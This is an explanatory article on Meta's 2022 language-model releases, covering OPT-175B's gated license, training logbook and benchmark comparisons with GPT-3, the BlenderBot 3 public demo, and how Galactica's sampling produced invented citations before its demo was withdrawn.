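# Meta's Open Releases Before Llama: OPT-175B and the Galactica Withdrawal

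## Meta's research lab and its practice of open publication

In 2022 Meta published two large language models, programs that write by predicting text piece by piece. OPT-175B, a replication of OpenAI's GPT-3 for researchers, came out in May. Galactica, a model for scientific text, followed in November, and Meta took down its public demo within days. Both came before Llama, the model family that is now the better-known example of Meta's openness, and both grew out of almost nine years of open publication by the company's AI researchers.

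Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, set up Facebook AI Research (FAIR) in late 2013, though the F later came to stand for "Fundamental". According to Meta's post for the lab's tenth anniversary, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg travelled to NeurIPS, a major AI conference, to recruit for it. He chose Yann LeCun to run the lab. LeCun, a French computer scientist, had kept working on neural networks through years when funding and interest were scarce. According to TNW's *How Facebook's Yann LeCun is charting a path to human-level artificial intelligence* (2020), he had almost complete freedom to organise the lab and made open research central to his plans.

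Publishing at FAIR is "not just a possibility, it's a requirement", LeCun said in a London talk reported by Business Insider. The article contrasted the lab with Apple, whose researchers could attend conferences but gave no talks about their work. FAIR also released software along with its papers. It built fastText, a tool for sorting text into categories, in 2016, and by 2018 the tool covered 157 languages. PyTorch, a toolkit for building and training neural networks, followed at the start of 2017. Less than two years later, when the lab turned five, Facebook wrote that PyTorch was the second-fastest-growing open-source project on the code-sharing site GitHub.

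### Reproducibility and Papers with Code

Joelle Pineau, a computer scientist at McGill University in Montreal, joined Facebook in May 2017 and became the lab's leading voice on reproducibility, which means that another team can follow a paper and get the same result. Machine learning results often cannot be reproduced. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) cites an analysis of 18 algorithms from top conferences in which only seven could be reproduced, and simple rules of thumb could beat six of those seven. Results depend on fine tuning and particular hardware, reviewers work to short deadlines, and much of the leading work runs on computers that most researchers cannot use.

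Pineau answered in 2019 with the Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist, which lists the details authors should report about their experiments. She was a managing director of FAIR by the time DevClass covered the checklist's successor. She took charge of Meta's whole research division in 2023, according to the Associated Press' *Meta AI research division boss, face of company's 'open-source' approach, is stepping down* (2025).

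In December 2019 Facebook also acquired Papers with Code, a website that dealt with the same problem. Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor had started it the year before because, as Taylor told Lambert in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, people trying to reproduce a paper could not find its code. The site linked papers to working implementations. Its founders then spent a month entering every leaderboard they could find, so that visitors could look up the best reported score on a given test, and the audience grew to a million users a month. The site joined Facebook with an assurance that it would stay a "neutral, open and free resource". Four months later its team published a checklist for complete code releases, based partly on Pineau's. Facebook AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* (2020) announced that NeurIPS had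 made the new checklist part of that year's submission process.

Stojnic and Taylor also wanted the site to host trained models, but Taylor told Lambert that Facebook's leadership refused because hosting them might expose the company to legal risk. The two had meanwhile concluded that computing power would determine who mattered in AI, and that a few large models were replacing many small ones, including those behind their own site. They moved into research, and their work there led to Galactica. Taylor said their aim was still to organise information and make new scientific results easier to find.

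### Language models and degrees of access

A language model is a neural network that estimates which piece of text comes next. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The models Meta trained for *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues, 2021) had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and could take in 2,048 at a time. For each position in the text, the network gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training runs the network over existing text and adjusts its weights, the learned numbers also called parameters, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. Artetxe and colleagues did this over 300 billion tokens. To generate text, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

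A network with only this training is called a base model. It continues whatever text it receives, and nobody has trained it to follow instructions or refuse requests. The training also doesn't check whether sentences are true, so a likely continuation can be false or cite an article that doesn't exist. The field calls such output hallucination. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, made base models interesting despite these limits. It had 175 billion parameters and could perform a new task when given a few worked examples in its input, without further training.

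Meta's models of December 2021 were meant to achieve similar abilities with less computation. The largest dense model, one in which every weight helps to process every token, had 13 billion parameters. The largest sparse model had 1.1 trillion, most of them in groups called experts. In every second layer, a routing component sent each token to two of 512 experts, so most of the weights were not used for any given token. Training this model took about 30% more computation than training a dense model of 6.7 billion parameters, and Artetxe and colleagues found that it consistently did better. Meta made the code and models public for research use. However, Artetxe and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3 had taken about thirteen times as much computation as training Meta's largest dense model. Nobody outside a few companies could examine a dense model of GPT-3's size, and five months later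 Meta offered OPT-175B to fill that gap.

In 2022, outsiders' access to language models ranged from none to nearly complete. Google kept its PaLM model closed, so Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, could compare their own model with it only through the scores Google had reported. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an interface that took customers' text and returned more text, but it kept the weights and code. OPT-175B was a gated release, in which Meta gave the weights to researchers whose applications it approved, for noncommercial use. The smaller OPT models had open weights, meaning that anyone could download them, even if the license limited their use. EleutherAI, a research collective, gave outsiders more access than Meta did. In February 2022 it released GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, with its code, and it had already published the Pile, the 812-gigabyte text collection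 used to train the model.

These steps do not always come in order. *GPT-Free*, a 2022 news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, mentions an opposite case, the 1.6-trillion-parameter Switch Transformer, for which Google published the code but not the weights. Someone with only the code can train such a model only if they can pay for the computers. Someone with the weights can run the model, look inside it and train it further. Someone who also has the training data can check whether it contains a particular test question.

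Offering a demo, a public web page where anyone can query a model running on the developer's computers, is a separate choice from all of these. A company can offer a demo without releasing the model's weights, or release the weights without a demo. Meta offered both a demo and the weights for Galactica, and the weights stayed available after it took down the demo.

### The arguments for openness and for caution

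The case for releasing models is that outsiders find faults insiders miss, that scientific results need replication, and that a few rich firms should not decide by themselves what counts as harm.

Of these, replication had the best evidence in 2022, because Meta's own researchers had run into the problem. Artetxe and colleagues tried to check GPT-3's published scores through the paid interface and could not reproduce those on SuperGLUE, a well-known set of language tests. They learned only through private correspondence with GPT-3's developers that the original tests had used a different procedure. OpenAI had not published which of the models on sale corresponded to which size in its paper, so the Meta team had to guess. Zhang and colleagues later suspected that the interface added safety controls that the original GPT-3 lacked. Researchers who rely on such an interface don't know exactly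 what they are testing, and the product may change before anyone can repeat the test.

Pineau told *MIT Technology Review* in May 2022 that "the ability for others to scrutinize your work" was an important part of research. She said that many of her colleagues had come from universities and knew how far those had fallen behind industry in the means to build large language models. She hoped that others would examine the work critically or build on it. In the lab's tenth-anniversary post, Meta wrote that aiming to share work openly also pushed its own researchers towards higher standards of quality and responsibility. *GPT-Free* quotes Maarten Sap of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who would have loved to use OPT-175B but pointed out that few research labs had the equipment to run it.

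In the OPT paper, Zhang and colleagues argued that the research community as a whole should define risk, harm, bias and toxicity, and that it needed models to study in order to do so.

LeCun's reasons for openness changed over time. In 2020 he told TNW that being a few months ahead of Google was of little use when nobody yet had the science for what Facebook wanted to build, so the company gained by helping the whole field advance. Later, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he called the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else" and said one obstacle was people who want to keep AI systems under lock and key for security reasons.

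People who favor withholding weights argue that nobody can recall them after release. If a serious fault turns up in a model behind a paid interface, the developer can correct it, block certain requests, close a customer's account or switch the model off. A developer who has published the weights can post a better version, but every copy of the old one still works. The developer also can't see how a downloaded model is used, because it runs on someone else's computers, whereas queries to an interface pass through the developer's own. A license can forbid certain uses, but it does little to stop people who ignore it, and further training can undo any restraint the developer trained in. Because a mistaken release is permanent and a delay is not, they conclude that developers should hold weights back until the risks are better understood.

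How far the two positions conflict depends on who needs the weights. Replication and fault-finding require competent researchers with suitable computers, and a gated release can reach them without reaching everybody. The premise about harm fits gating less well, because a developer that approves applicants is choosing who examines its model. Gating also works only as long as every recipient keeps the files private. The danger of a release depends on what people can do with the model that they could not have done without it. The argument leaves that question open, so irreversibility by itself does not show that a release is dangerous.

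Meta also had business reasons, which its people stated openly. LeCun said that the best scientists would refuse to join a lab where they could not talk about their work, and that rivals who copied Facebook's technology would still lack its means of deploying it. TNW added that open research let Facebook influence what other researchers worked on. *GPT-Free* interpreted the OPT release as a goodwill gesture by a company criticized for spreading hatred and misinformation, a way to accustom young engineers to Meta's coding practices, and a rebuke to OpenAI, which had drawn criticism for withholding GPT-3's code. When Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, said, "We're not a charity." In the interview, carried by GPB as *Meta president of global affairs Nick Clegg expresses confidence*, he said he expected Meta's products to benefit from outside innovation.

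A company whose openness rests partly on business interest may become less open when that interest changes, though this motive does not weaken the scientific case for openness.

### What became of the people and the website

Both of the lab's main advocates of openness left Meta in 2025. Pineau announced her departure on 1 April, and Silicon UK's *Meta AI Head Announces Departure* gives her last day as 30 May. Channels TV (2025) reported that LeCun confirmed on 19 November that he would leave at the end of the year, after twelve years at the company, to found a startup. He had directed FAIR for five years and been chief AI scientist for seven, and he called creating the lab his proudest non-technical achievement, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*. TechWorld BD's *Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun to quit, plans AMI startup* (2025) noted that his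 announcement followed weeks of restructuring and layoffs that affected FAIR. He was executive chairman of the new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, when he and Manyika published *Learning Abstractions* (2026). Meta announced a renewed focus on open weights in August 2026.

Papers with Code closed between the two departures. Taylor had told Lambert that the site was easy to forget, but that "if it went away, everyone would go crazy". Meta shut it down without notice on 24 July 2025, and its address soon led to a page of popular papers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Papers with Code, retired* (2026), Codesota, a commercial successor, counts 9,327 leaderboards and 79,817 links between papers and code that went offline. Volunteers had saved copies of much of the data, but López-Moreno and colleagues consider the loss partly permanent because third parties had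 contributed many of the entries. They conclude that a corporate owner cannot guarantee that a public scientific resource will survive. In *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (2026), Niels, a Hugging Face engineer, described the site's revival at a new address in May 2026, starting with about 3,000 evaluation results.

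## OPT-175B: a copy of GPT-3 for researchers

Meta announced OPT, short for Open Pre-trained Transformers, on 3 May 2022. Like GPT-3, the OPT models are transformers, a type of neural network. Anyone could download the smaller models, but researchers had to apply for the largest, OPT-175B. Meta also published the code for training and running the models, and the logbook its engineers kept each day while training OPT-175B. According to Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022), this was the first release of a language system so large to include both the trained model and the code.

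At launch, the freely downloadable models had between 125 million and 30 billion parameters, and Meta promised one with 66 billion soon. Reports differ on when it was released. The Decoder's *Meta releases largest open source AI language model to date* (2022) has an update about it dated 23 May, while Weights & Biases' *Meta AI's OPT-66B Is Finally Available* is dated 23 June. June is more likely, because Zhang and colleagues' revision of the OPT paper that month listed it among the models open to everyone.

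### The license and the application process

Meta released all the models under one noncommercial research license. Hugging Face, which hosted copies of the smaller ones, at first listed OPT-30B under the permissive MIT license. It corrected this after a user asked about it in a forum thread, *Facebook/opt-30b license*.

Meta's *OPT-175B License Agreement* (2022) let people copy, modify and distribute the software for noncommercial research. It prohibited commercial or production use, military and nuclear purposes, biometric processing, and surveillance, including research on surveillance. The prohibitions also covered the model's output, so a company could not use that output in a product. The license ended automatically if a user broke it, and Meta could end it at any time by giving notice.

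In IEEE Spectrum's *Meta's Challenge to OpenAI*, Connor Leahy, a founder of EleutherAI, called the release a good step for open science but said access on request under a noncommercial license "falls short of truly open". He was right by the usual definition, since an open-source license may not exclude businesses or particular fields of work. Headlines that called OPT open source were wrong about the models. In its announcement, Meta used that term for the code and described the release as a whole as open science.

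Meta gave several reasons for these terms. Zhang and colleagues considered the technology "premature for commercial deployment", because nobody had examined the training data closely enough and testing methods were still inconsistent. They hoped that a noncommercial license would direct early work towards measuring the models' limitations, including problems that companies had little incentive to study. They also wanted to spare other groups the cost and emissions of training a similar model.

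Sameer Singh, a language-model researcher at the University of California, Irvine, suspected that the restrictions "have less to do with potential damage than claimed", according to UC Irvine's *Meta's Challenge to OpenAI*, an extract from the same article. He thought that limiting commercial access might be the only way for a company to justify building and releasing such models. He also favored commercial access to at least the smaller models, because it can show their practical limitations. Joelle Pineau acknowledged to IEEE Spectrum that many groups inside Meta were interested in using OPT-175B commercially. The license did not prevent this, since Meta owned the model. Their interest is consistent with Singh's suspicion but doesn't prove it, because a company that really thought the technology was premature would also have banned commercial use.

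Researchers had to fill in a request form to get OPT-175B itself. Academics and people in government, civil society and industry research labs could apply. According to Meta AI's *Applications of Meta's OPT-175B* (2022), the company gave priority to applicants who linked to earlier publications, had a university or industry lab email address, and described their planned research in detail. Staff checked every request by hand before sending a download link. By 26 July, more than 4,500 individuals and institutions had asked for access, and Meta had granted it to 668 entities in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industry labs. These totals do not give an acceptance rate, because the first counts individuals as well as institutions.

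These criteria conflicted with one of the release's aims, to "bring more voices to the table". A civil-society group was eligible, but without publications or an academic address it had to wait behind university labs. Meta described the ranking as a way to expand access gradually.

Approved applicants still needed computers that could run the model, and Maarten Sap had pointed out that few labs had them. The model's 175 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, several times the memory of any single chip then on sale for this work. Meta AI said its code could run the model on 16 NVIDIA V100 chips, an older type, and Pineau spoke of "a relatively modest compute budget". That was modest compared with what training required, but still more than many university groups had.

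Outsiders soon reduced the hardware requirement, which they could do only because they had the weights. Alpa, an independent project, made OPT-175B run on a wider range of older chips, according to RepoMind's *Metaseq*, a copy of the front page of Meta's code. In October 2022 Frantar and colleagues presented GPTQ, a method that compressed the weights to three or four bits each with little loss of accuracy. At three bits, 175 billion weights need about 66 gigabytes, so the team could run the model on a single 80-gigabyte chip. Sap's objection, sound in May, was therefore much weaker by the end of the year.

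### Training the model

Zhang and colleagues assembled the training text from existing public collections. It consisted of unpublished books, stories, news articles up to September 2021, parts of the Pile, and Reddit discussions, almost all in English. They removed near-duplicate documents and kept only the longest chain of comments from each Reddit thread, which cut the Reddit data by about two thirds. They left out parts of the Pile that made training less stable in trials with a smaller model. The result was about 180 billion tokens, or 800 gigabytes of text.

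The training schedule covered 300 billion tokens, so the model went through the collection about 1.7 times on average. Meta used 992 NVIDIA A100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Each chip reached up to 147 trillion arithmetic operations per second (147 TFLOP/s), which Meta AI reported was about 17 percent faster than the speed NVIDIA's researchers had published for similar hardware.

These figures are enough to estimate how long the training should have taken. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, go into predicting the next token, and about four into working out how to adjust each weight. For OPT-175B this gives:

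6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ operations

At full speed, the 992 chips together performed about 1.46 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. At that rate, training would take 2.16 million seconds, or 25 days.

Large training runs often need more operations than this because the chips cannot hold all the intermediate results, called activations, that the adjustment step requires. The software can discard many of them and recompute them later. Recomputing all of them repeats the prediction step, which raises the factor from six to eight and the total to 4.2 × 10²³ operations. At the same speed, that takes about 33 days.

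The higher estimate matches the team's own. Susan Zhang, the OPT paper's first author, described the project in a talk at NeurIPS in December 2022, and Teague (2022) published notes on the talk in *Has It Trained Yet?*. Five engineers had about 1,000 chips for three months, and they calculated early on that they would need about 33 days of continuous training.

The main run lasted 63 days, from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, nearly twice as long as uninterrupted training would have taken. Much of the difference came from breakdowns and restarts, which the logbook describes in detail. Some may also have come from chips running below their top speed, since 147 trillion operations per second was a maximum.

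### What the logbook recorded

The logbook is 114 pages long. Teague reports that the team made about ten false starts in the first month, changing settings and often changing them back. A bug in the code that split the model's calculations across chips wasted some of that work, according to *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes built around the OPT run. The notes also quote the engineers' reminder that idle machines cost $2,500 an hour. If that price covered the whole cluster, which would mean about $2.50 per chip, the two-month run cost about $3.8 million.

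Zhang and colleagues reported that hardware failures forced engineers to restart training by hand at least 35 times and to replace more than 100 machines over two months. They estimated that training restarted automatically another 70 times or more. After each manual stop, the team ran tests to find the faulty machines, removed them, and continued from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model.

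The training itself was also unstable. Engineers track a number called the loss, which is high when the model gives the real next token a low probability. It should fall as training goes on, but in the OPT run it repeatedly shot upwards, or diverged. Each time, the team returned to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, which determines how far each update moves the weights. The model's weights were stored as 16-bit numbers, which cannot represent very small values, so the software multiplied the loss by a scaling factor to keep small adjustments from being rounded to zero. Zhang and colleagues noticed that this factor tended to collapse to zero when the loss diverged, so they restarted from checkpoints where it was still at least 1. They also tried a simpler training algorithm, but the model soon stopped improving and they switched back.

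Papers on large models usually leave such things out. Zhang and colleagues say this is partly because testing each change separately would require far more computing power. The logbook records what the engineers did and often why, but nobody reran the training without a given change to see whether it had mattered. In Teague's account, the team made most decisions through debate, and exact reproduction remained a distant goal.

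Leahy said that publishing the logbook was unprecedented as far as he knew, and Singh thought this kind of information might be more useful to researchers than the model. The logbook let any group read about the mistakes, even though few could train a model of this size.

Meta also published an estimate of the run's carbon emissions, 75 tons of CO2 equivalent against 500 tons for GPT-3, and credited efficient software and newer chips for the difference. Zhang and colleagues added that the total would be about twice as high if it included preliminary experiments, the smaller models and time lost to breakdowns. Developers also count emissions in different ways. The saving was probably real, but the announcement's claim of "one-seventh the carbon footprint" compares two estimates that may not cover the same things.

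### How close it came to GPT-3

Zhang and colleagues compared OPT with GPT-3 on 16 standard language tasks, such as choosing a sensible ending for a story or answering school science questions. They used GPT-3's prompts and followed its test procedure as closely as they could. When the input contained no worked examples, OPT roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and did worse on three. On the remaining three, both families' scores varied erratically as the models grew larger, probably because the test sets had only 56, 104 and 277 questions.

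OPT did less well when the input included one or more examples. In a chart caption, Meta's researchers describe it as lagging behind GPT-3, although in the main text they call the average results similar. Those averages leave out two tasks that seemed to favor one model family over the other. On one of them, MultiRC, the researchers again failed to reproduce GPT-3's published score through OpenAI's interface, so part of the measured gap may come from the testing procedure rather than the models.

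*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), known as HELM, avoids this problem. In this independent test, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford put 30 models through the same tasks under the same conditions. OPT-175B ranked slightly above the original GPT-3 in accuracy and far below text-davinci-002, a newer OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. Meta had reproduced the 2020 model's performance reasonably well, but OpenAI was already selling a better model when OPT-175B was released.

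OPT-175B had not been trained to follow instructions, and Zhang and colleagues found that it often responded to a direct command by writing a dialogue that began with the command instead of carrying it out. It also repeated itself, got stuck in loops and stated falsehoods.

### Bias and toxicity

On tests of bias and offensive language, OPT-175B's results ranged from slightly better than GPT-3's to clearly worse. CrowS-Pairs consists of paired sentences, one expressing a stereotype and the other contradicting it. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotype a higher probability, so 50 would mean no overall preference. OPT-175B scored 69.5 and GPT-3 scored 67.2. OPT-175B was worse in seven of the nine categories, equal on disability and better on religion. On StereoSet, another test of stereotypes, it did slightly better, with a stereotype score of 59.9 against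 GPT-3's 60.8. These two tests give little reason to conclude that either model was much more biased than the other.

The evidence on toxicity, meaning rude, hateful or threatening language, was clearer. The team had OPT-175B complete each of 10,000 sentence openings 25 times, and it produced toxic text more often than GPT-3 or Google's PaLM. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the cause was unmoderated Reddit discussions in the training data, which might also explain why OPT-175B was better than GPT-3 at recognizing racist and sexist statements. They also suspected that OpenAI's interface had safety controls, which may have made GPT-3 look less toxic than it was.

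Meta knew all this before the release and did nothing to reduce it. Zhang and colleagues explained that their main goal was to replicate GPT-3, and they advised anyone building on OPT to add safeguards or, where appropriate, not to use it at all. This is a good defense for research, because studying where toxic output comes from, or whether a remedy works, requires a model that hasn't already had one applied. The defense is stronger for OPT-175B, which went to screened applicants, than for OPT-66B, which anyone could download and which was trained on the same kind of data. For the smaller models, Meta relied on the license and users' judgment.

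### What researchers did with it

Meta AI's July update listed the subjects applicants wanted to work on, including protein design, mathematical proofs, clinical data, translation for languages with little written material, content moderation and bias in survey interviews. The update reported no results from these plans.

The completed work is mostly about language models themselves. GPTQ used the whole OPT family to test compression at different sizes, and HELM used OPT-175B as one of its subjects. Both depended on Meta's decisions to train a range of models in similar ways and to release weights that outsiders could run. Pineau had predicted that people would build chatbots and translation systems on OPT and also "pull it apart" to find its flaws, though Meta itself built the best-known chatbot based on OPT.

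### BlenderBot 3

In August 2022, three months after the OPT release, Meta put a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes training OPT-175B further on conversations, question-and-answer sets and examples meant to make its replies safer. For each message, the model first decided whether to search the internet or consult its stored notes on the conversation. When it searched, it wrote a query, picked a relevant passage from the results and used it in its reply. Meta released the chatbot's code and the weights for three sizes of the model, the two larger ones built on OPT.

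Shuster and colleagues planned to use a public demo for research, by collecting real conversations, publishing them and using them to improve later versions. Paid testers are expensive and follow instructions, so their conversations may not resemble those of people who choose to use a chatbot. The team knew a public demo was risky and cited Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot that hostile users had manipulated in 2016. According to Inverse, users had to promise before chatting that they would not deliberately provoke offensive statements.

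The chatbot made offensive statements within days. Fortune (2022) described a screenshot in which it said that Jews were "overrepresented among America's super rich", and others in which it gave contradictory opinions of Donald Trump. In CNN Business' *It didn't take long for Meta's new chatbot to say something offensive*, Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of language models, advised people not to take such systems seriously.

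Meta left the chatbot online. Pineau admitted it was "painful to see some of these offensive responses" but argued that public demos were necessary for building better systems, and she pointed to the warning Meta had given at launch. In the same statement, Meta AI (2022) reported it had collected 70,000 conversations. A quarter of participants had given feedback on 260,000 of the chatbot's messages, flagging 0.11 percent as inappropriate, 1.36 percent as nonsensical and 1 percent as off-topic.

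If the percentages refer to all 260,000 messages, users flagged fewer than 300 as inappropriate. That suggests most conversations contained nothing seriously offensive, but three quarters of participants gave no feedback, and a person who agrees with a slur is unlikely to report it. A low average rate is also a poor measure of how bad the worst replies were, and those were the ones that spread online.

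Letting the public chat with OPT-175B also seemed to contradict the May paper, in which Zhang and colleagues wrote that the model was not for "production use or real-world deployments". BlenderBot 3 was a research demo, not a product, and its makers had followed the paper's advice to train any chatbot further on selected conversations. For users, though, the distinction consisted of a notice they accepted before their first message.

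## Galactica: the model, the demo and its withdrawal

On 15 November 2022, three months after its BlenderBot 3 demo, Meta opened a public demo of Galactica, a model trained mainly on scientific papers. Its developers hoped that such models would replace search engines as the way people access scientific knowledge.

The Papers with Code team developed Galactica. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) starts with the volume of research. The preprint server arXiv alone received an average of 516 papers a day in May 2022. A search engine can find documents, but people still have to read them and write the reviews, encyclopedia articles and database entries that organize their contents. The team argued that a language model could take over some of that work, because training combines information from many documents in one set of weights. A user could then ask for a literature review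 instead of a list of links.

The team also had a more immediate use in mind. Ross Taylor, the lead author, told Lambert that they had an agreement with Overleaf, an online editor for scientific papers, to build a writing assistant that would supply citations on request.

### A model trained on papers

Galactica's training corpus contained 106 billion tokens, compared with 180 billion for OPT's. About 83 percent of the tokens came from 48 million papers, an average of about 1,800 per paper. Full articles are usually much longer, so many of the entries were probably abstracts. Most of the rest was code, reference works and scientific databases, and only 1 percent came from general web pages. Taylor and colleagues wanted to find out whether a small, carefully selected collection could replace the huge and mostly unselected ones used to train other models.

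The model trained on 450 billion tokens, about 4.25 passes through the collection. Earlier research had suggested that repeating training data does harm, but the loss on held-out text kept falling through four passes. In the largest model, it began to rise at the start of the fifth, a sign of overfitting, and the team stopped training there.

Meta trained Galactica in five sizes, from 125 million to 120 billion parameters. Training the largest took about 3.2 × 10²³ operations, estimated at six operations per parameter per token, which is nearly the same as OPT-175B. The team used the OPT project's training code and capped the size at 120 billion parameters so that the model could run on a single machine with A100 chips.

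Special tokens marked different kinds of content in the text. One pair enclosed the title of each cited paper and an author's surname, so a user could ask for a citation by typing the opening token. Another pair enclosed step-by-step working. Written solutions often omit steps that people do in their heads, and a model trained on them learns to omit those steps too, so the team added about 21,500 problems with fuller working. In one sample answer, about the force needed to lift a needle off water, the model rearranges the formula and then writes a short program to do the multiplication. The team didn't run such programs in its experiments, and the model predicted their results instead.

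These problems were part of a larger set of questions and tasks that made up about 0.3 percent of the training text. Galactica had no further training, and Taylor called it a base model in a comment that Willison (2023) reproduced.

### Test results

Taylor and colleagues compared the largest Galactica model with several others. OPT-175B had no score on MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Test | Galactica 120B | OPT-175B | Other models |
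|---|---|---|---|
| Writing out a named equation | 68.2% | 8.9% | GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) 49.0% |
| MATH | 20.4% | – | PaLM 8.8%, Minerva 33.6% |
| Mathematics questions from the MMLU exam set | 41.3% | 26.7% | Chinchilla 35.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 26% | 21% | BLOOM 19% |
| 57 mostly non-scientific tasks from BIG-bench | 45.3% | 42.6% | BLOOM 42.2% |

For the equation test, the team gave each model 434 names, such as "Bessel's differential equation", and checked by hand whether it produced the right formula in LaTeX, the notation scientists use to typeset mathematics. Galactica led by a large margin, but it had an advantage because the team had built the test and used it during development to find gaps in the training collection. The test also measures only whether a model can recall an equation, not whether it can use one.

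On the MATH benchmark, Galactica beat Google's PaLM, which had four and a half times as many parameters. Galactica scored 20.4 percent with an ordinary prompt containing five worked examples and only 16.6 percent with its markers for step-by-step working, so the markers do not explain its lead. Minerva, a version of PaLM with further training on mathematical text, was already well ahead of both models. Taylor considered MATH almost solved by the time he spoke to Lambert.

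TruthfulQA has 817 questions, many of which invite a common misconception as the answer. Galactica did better than the other models in the comparison but still chose a wrong answer about three times in four, even though it had been trained on selected academic text and recalled much of it. Taylor and colleagues concluded that poor training data could not be the only reason language models struggle with the test.

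Galactica also did better than OPT-175B on tests of bias and toxicity. It scored 60.5 on CrowS-Pairs, against 69.5 for OPT-175B, and it continued sentences with toxic language much less often. But the toxicity test covered only the next 20 tokens after a given opening. The demo wrote whole articles on any subject a visitor typed in, so the test is weak evidence of how a model behaves when someone asks for an article with an offensive title.

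The results in chemistry were more mixed. The largest model converted a compound's structural formula into its systematic name correctly 39.2 percent of the time, although the team had trained it on only 2 million of the 110 million compounds in PubChem. It was worse at predicting molecular properties than a specialist model that used the molecules' three-dimensional shapes.

### How a language model invents a reference

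Galactica did not look references up. It generated each title token by token, like any other text, using only its weights.

Taylor and colleagues tested how well this worked on 1,869 passages from papers they had kept out of training. They cut each passage off where its author had cited something and checked whether the model named the same paper. The 120-billion-parameter model did so 36.6 percent of the time, while a search system the team had tuned for the task was right 8.2 percent of the time. The model was still far from good enough to write a bibliography. If each attempt were independent, ten references in a row would all match about 4 times in 100,000 (0.366¹⁰ ≈ 0.00004). References within one article are not independent, because a model that gets one right in a familiar field is more likely to get the next one right too, but a long article without a mismatch would still be rare.

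A mismatched citation may still name a real paper, either one that would serve just as well or one that has little to do with the passage. Taylor told Lambert that when the model was uncertain about a citation, it sometimes cited a general review. The 36.6 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how often Galactica made papers up. The comparison with search doesn't account for invented papers either. A search system can return only papers in its index, so even its mistakes are real papers, while a language model may cite papers that don't exist.

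The team also tried identifying each paper by a code of letters and numbers, but chose titles. Titles gave more correct citations, but the smaller models also made up more citations when using them, since a title is ordinary text that a model can assemble from plausible words.

The demo's settings made errors more likely. Software that generates text can always pick the most likely next token or draw one at random according to the probabilities. A setting called the temperature, T, controls the draw. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while at a temperature close to 0 the software almost always picks the most likely token. Taylor told Lambert that the team raised the temperature to 0.7 for the demo because this improved the prose, although it made citations less accurate.

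Suppose three titles could fill a gap, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At a temperature of 0.7 the exponent is 1/0.7, or about 1.43:

0.5^1.43 ≈ 0.371  0.3^1.43 ≈ 0.179  0.2^1.43 ≈ 0.100

These add up to about 0.65, and dividing each by that total gives 0.57, 0.28 and 0.15. Sampling therefore picks a title other than the most likely one 43 percent of the time. If the original probabilities are accurate, always choosing the most likely title gives the right one half the time, while sampling does so only about 40 percent of the time.

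The model chooses a title token by token, not all at once as in the example, so it can start one real title and finish another. A sample passage in the Galactica paper cites both "Learning Phrase Representations Using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation" and "Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate". If the model begins the first title but draws "by" instead of "Using", the most likely continuation may be the end of the second. The result is "Learning Phrase Representations by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate", a convincing title that belongs to neither paper. The model then adds a surname, probably that of someone who works in the field. A lower temperature makes such jumps less common but can't rule them out, because choosing the most likely token at every step can still produce a title nobody has ever used.

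Taylor attributed the demo's trouble with citations more to implementation than to the idea itself. The sampling temperature can explain only part of the trouble, since the model also missed nearly two thirds of the references in the team's own test.

### From launch to pause

Taylor's team opened its code repository on the morning of Tuesday 15 November, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Model API for GALACTICA*. The team announced the model on Twitter the same day, saying Galactica could "summarize academic literature, solve math problems, generate Wiki articles, write scientific code" and more (reproduced in Greene 2022). On the website, Meta called it "a new interface to access and manipulate what we know about the universe", according to Ars Technica's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022). Visitors could type in a subject and get a literature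 review, an encyclopedia article, lecture notes or an answer to a question. In the comment Willison reproduced, Taylor said the team wanted to learn what scientific questions people would ask a language model, partly because those questions would be useful in later training.

The site also carried four warnings, by Taylor's count. One appeared with every output and read "Outputs may be unreliable! Language Models are prone to hallucinate text", according to AI Business' *Meta’s Galactica AI Criticized as ‘Dangerous’ for Science*. Gizmodo's *Meta AI Bot Contributed to Fake Research and Nonsense Before Being Pulled* reported that elsewhere on the site, Meta advised users to verify what they read and cautioned that text could look "very authentic and highly confident" and still be wrong.

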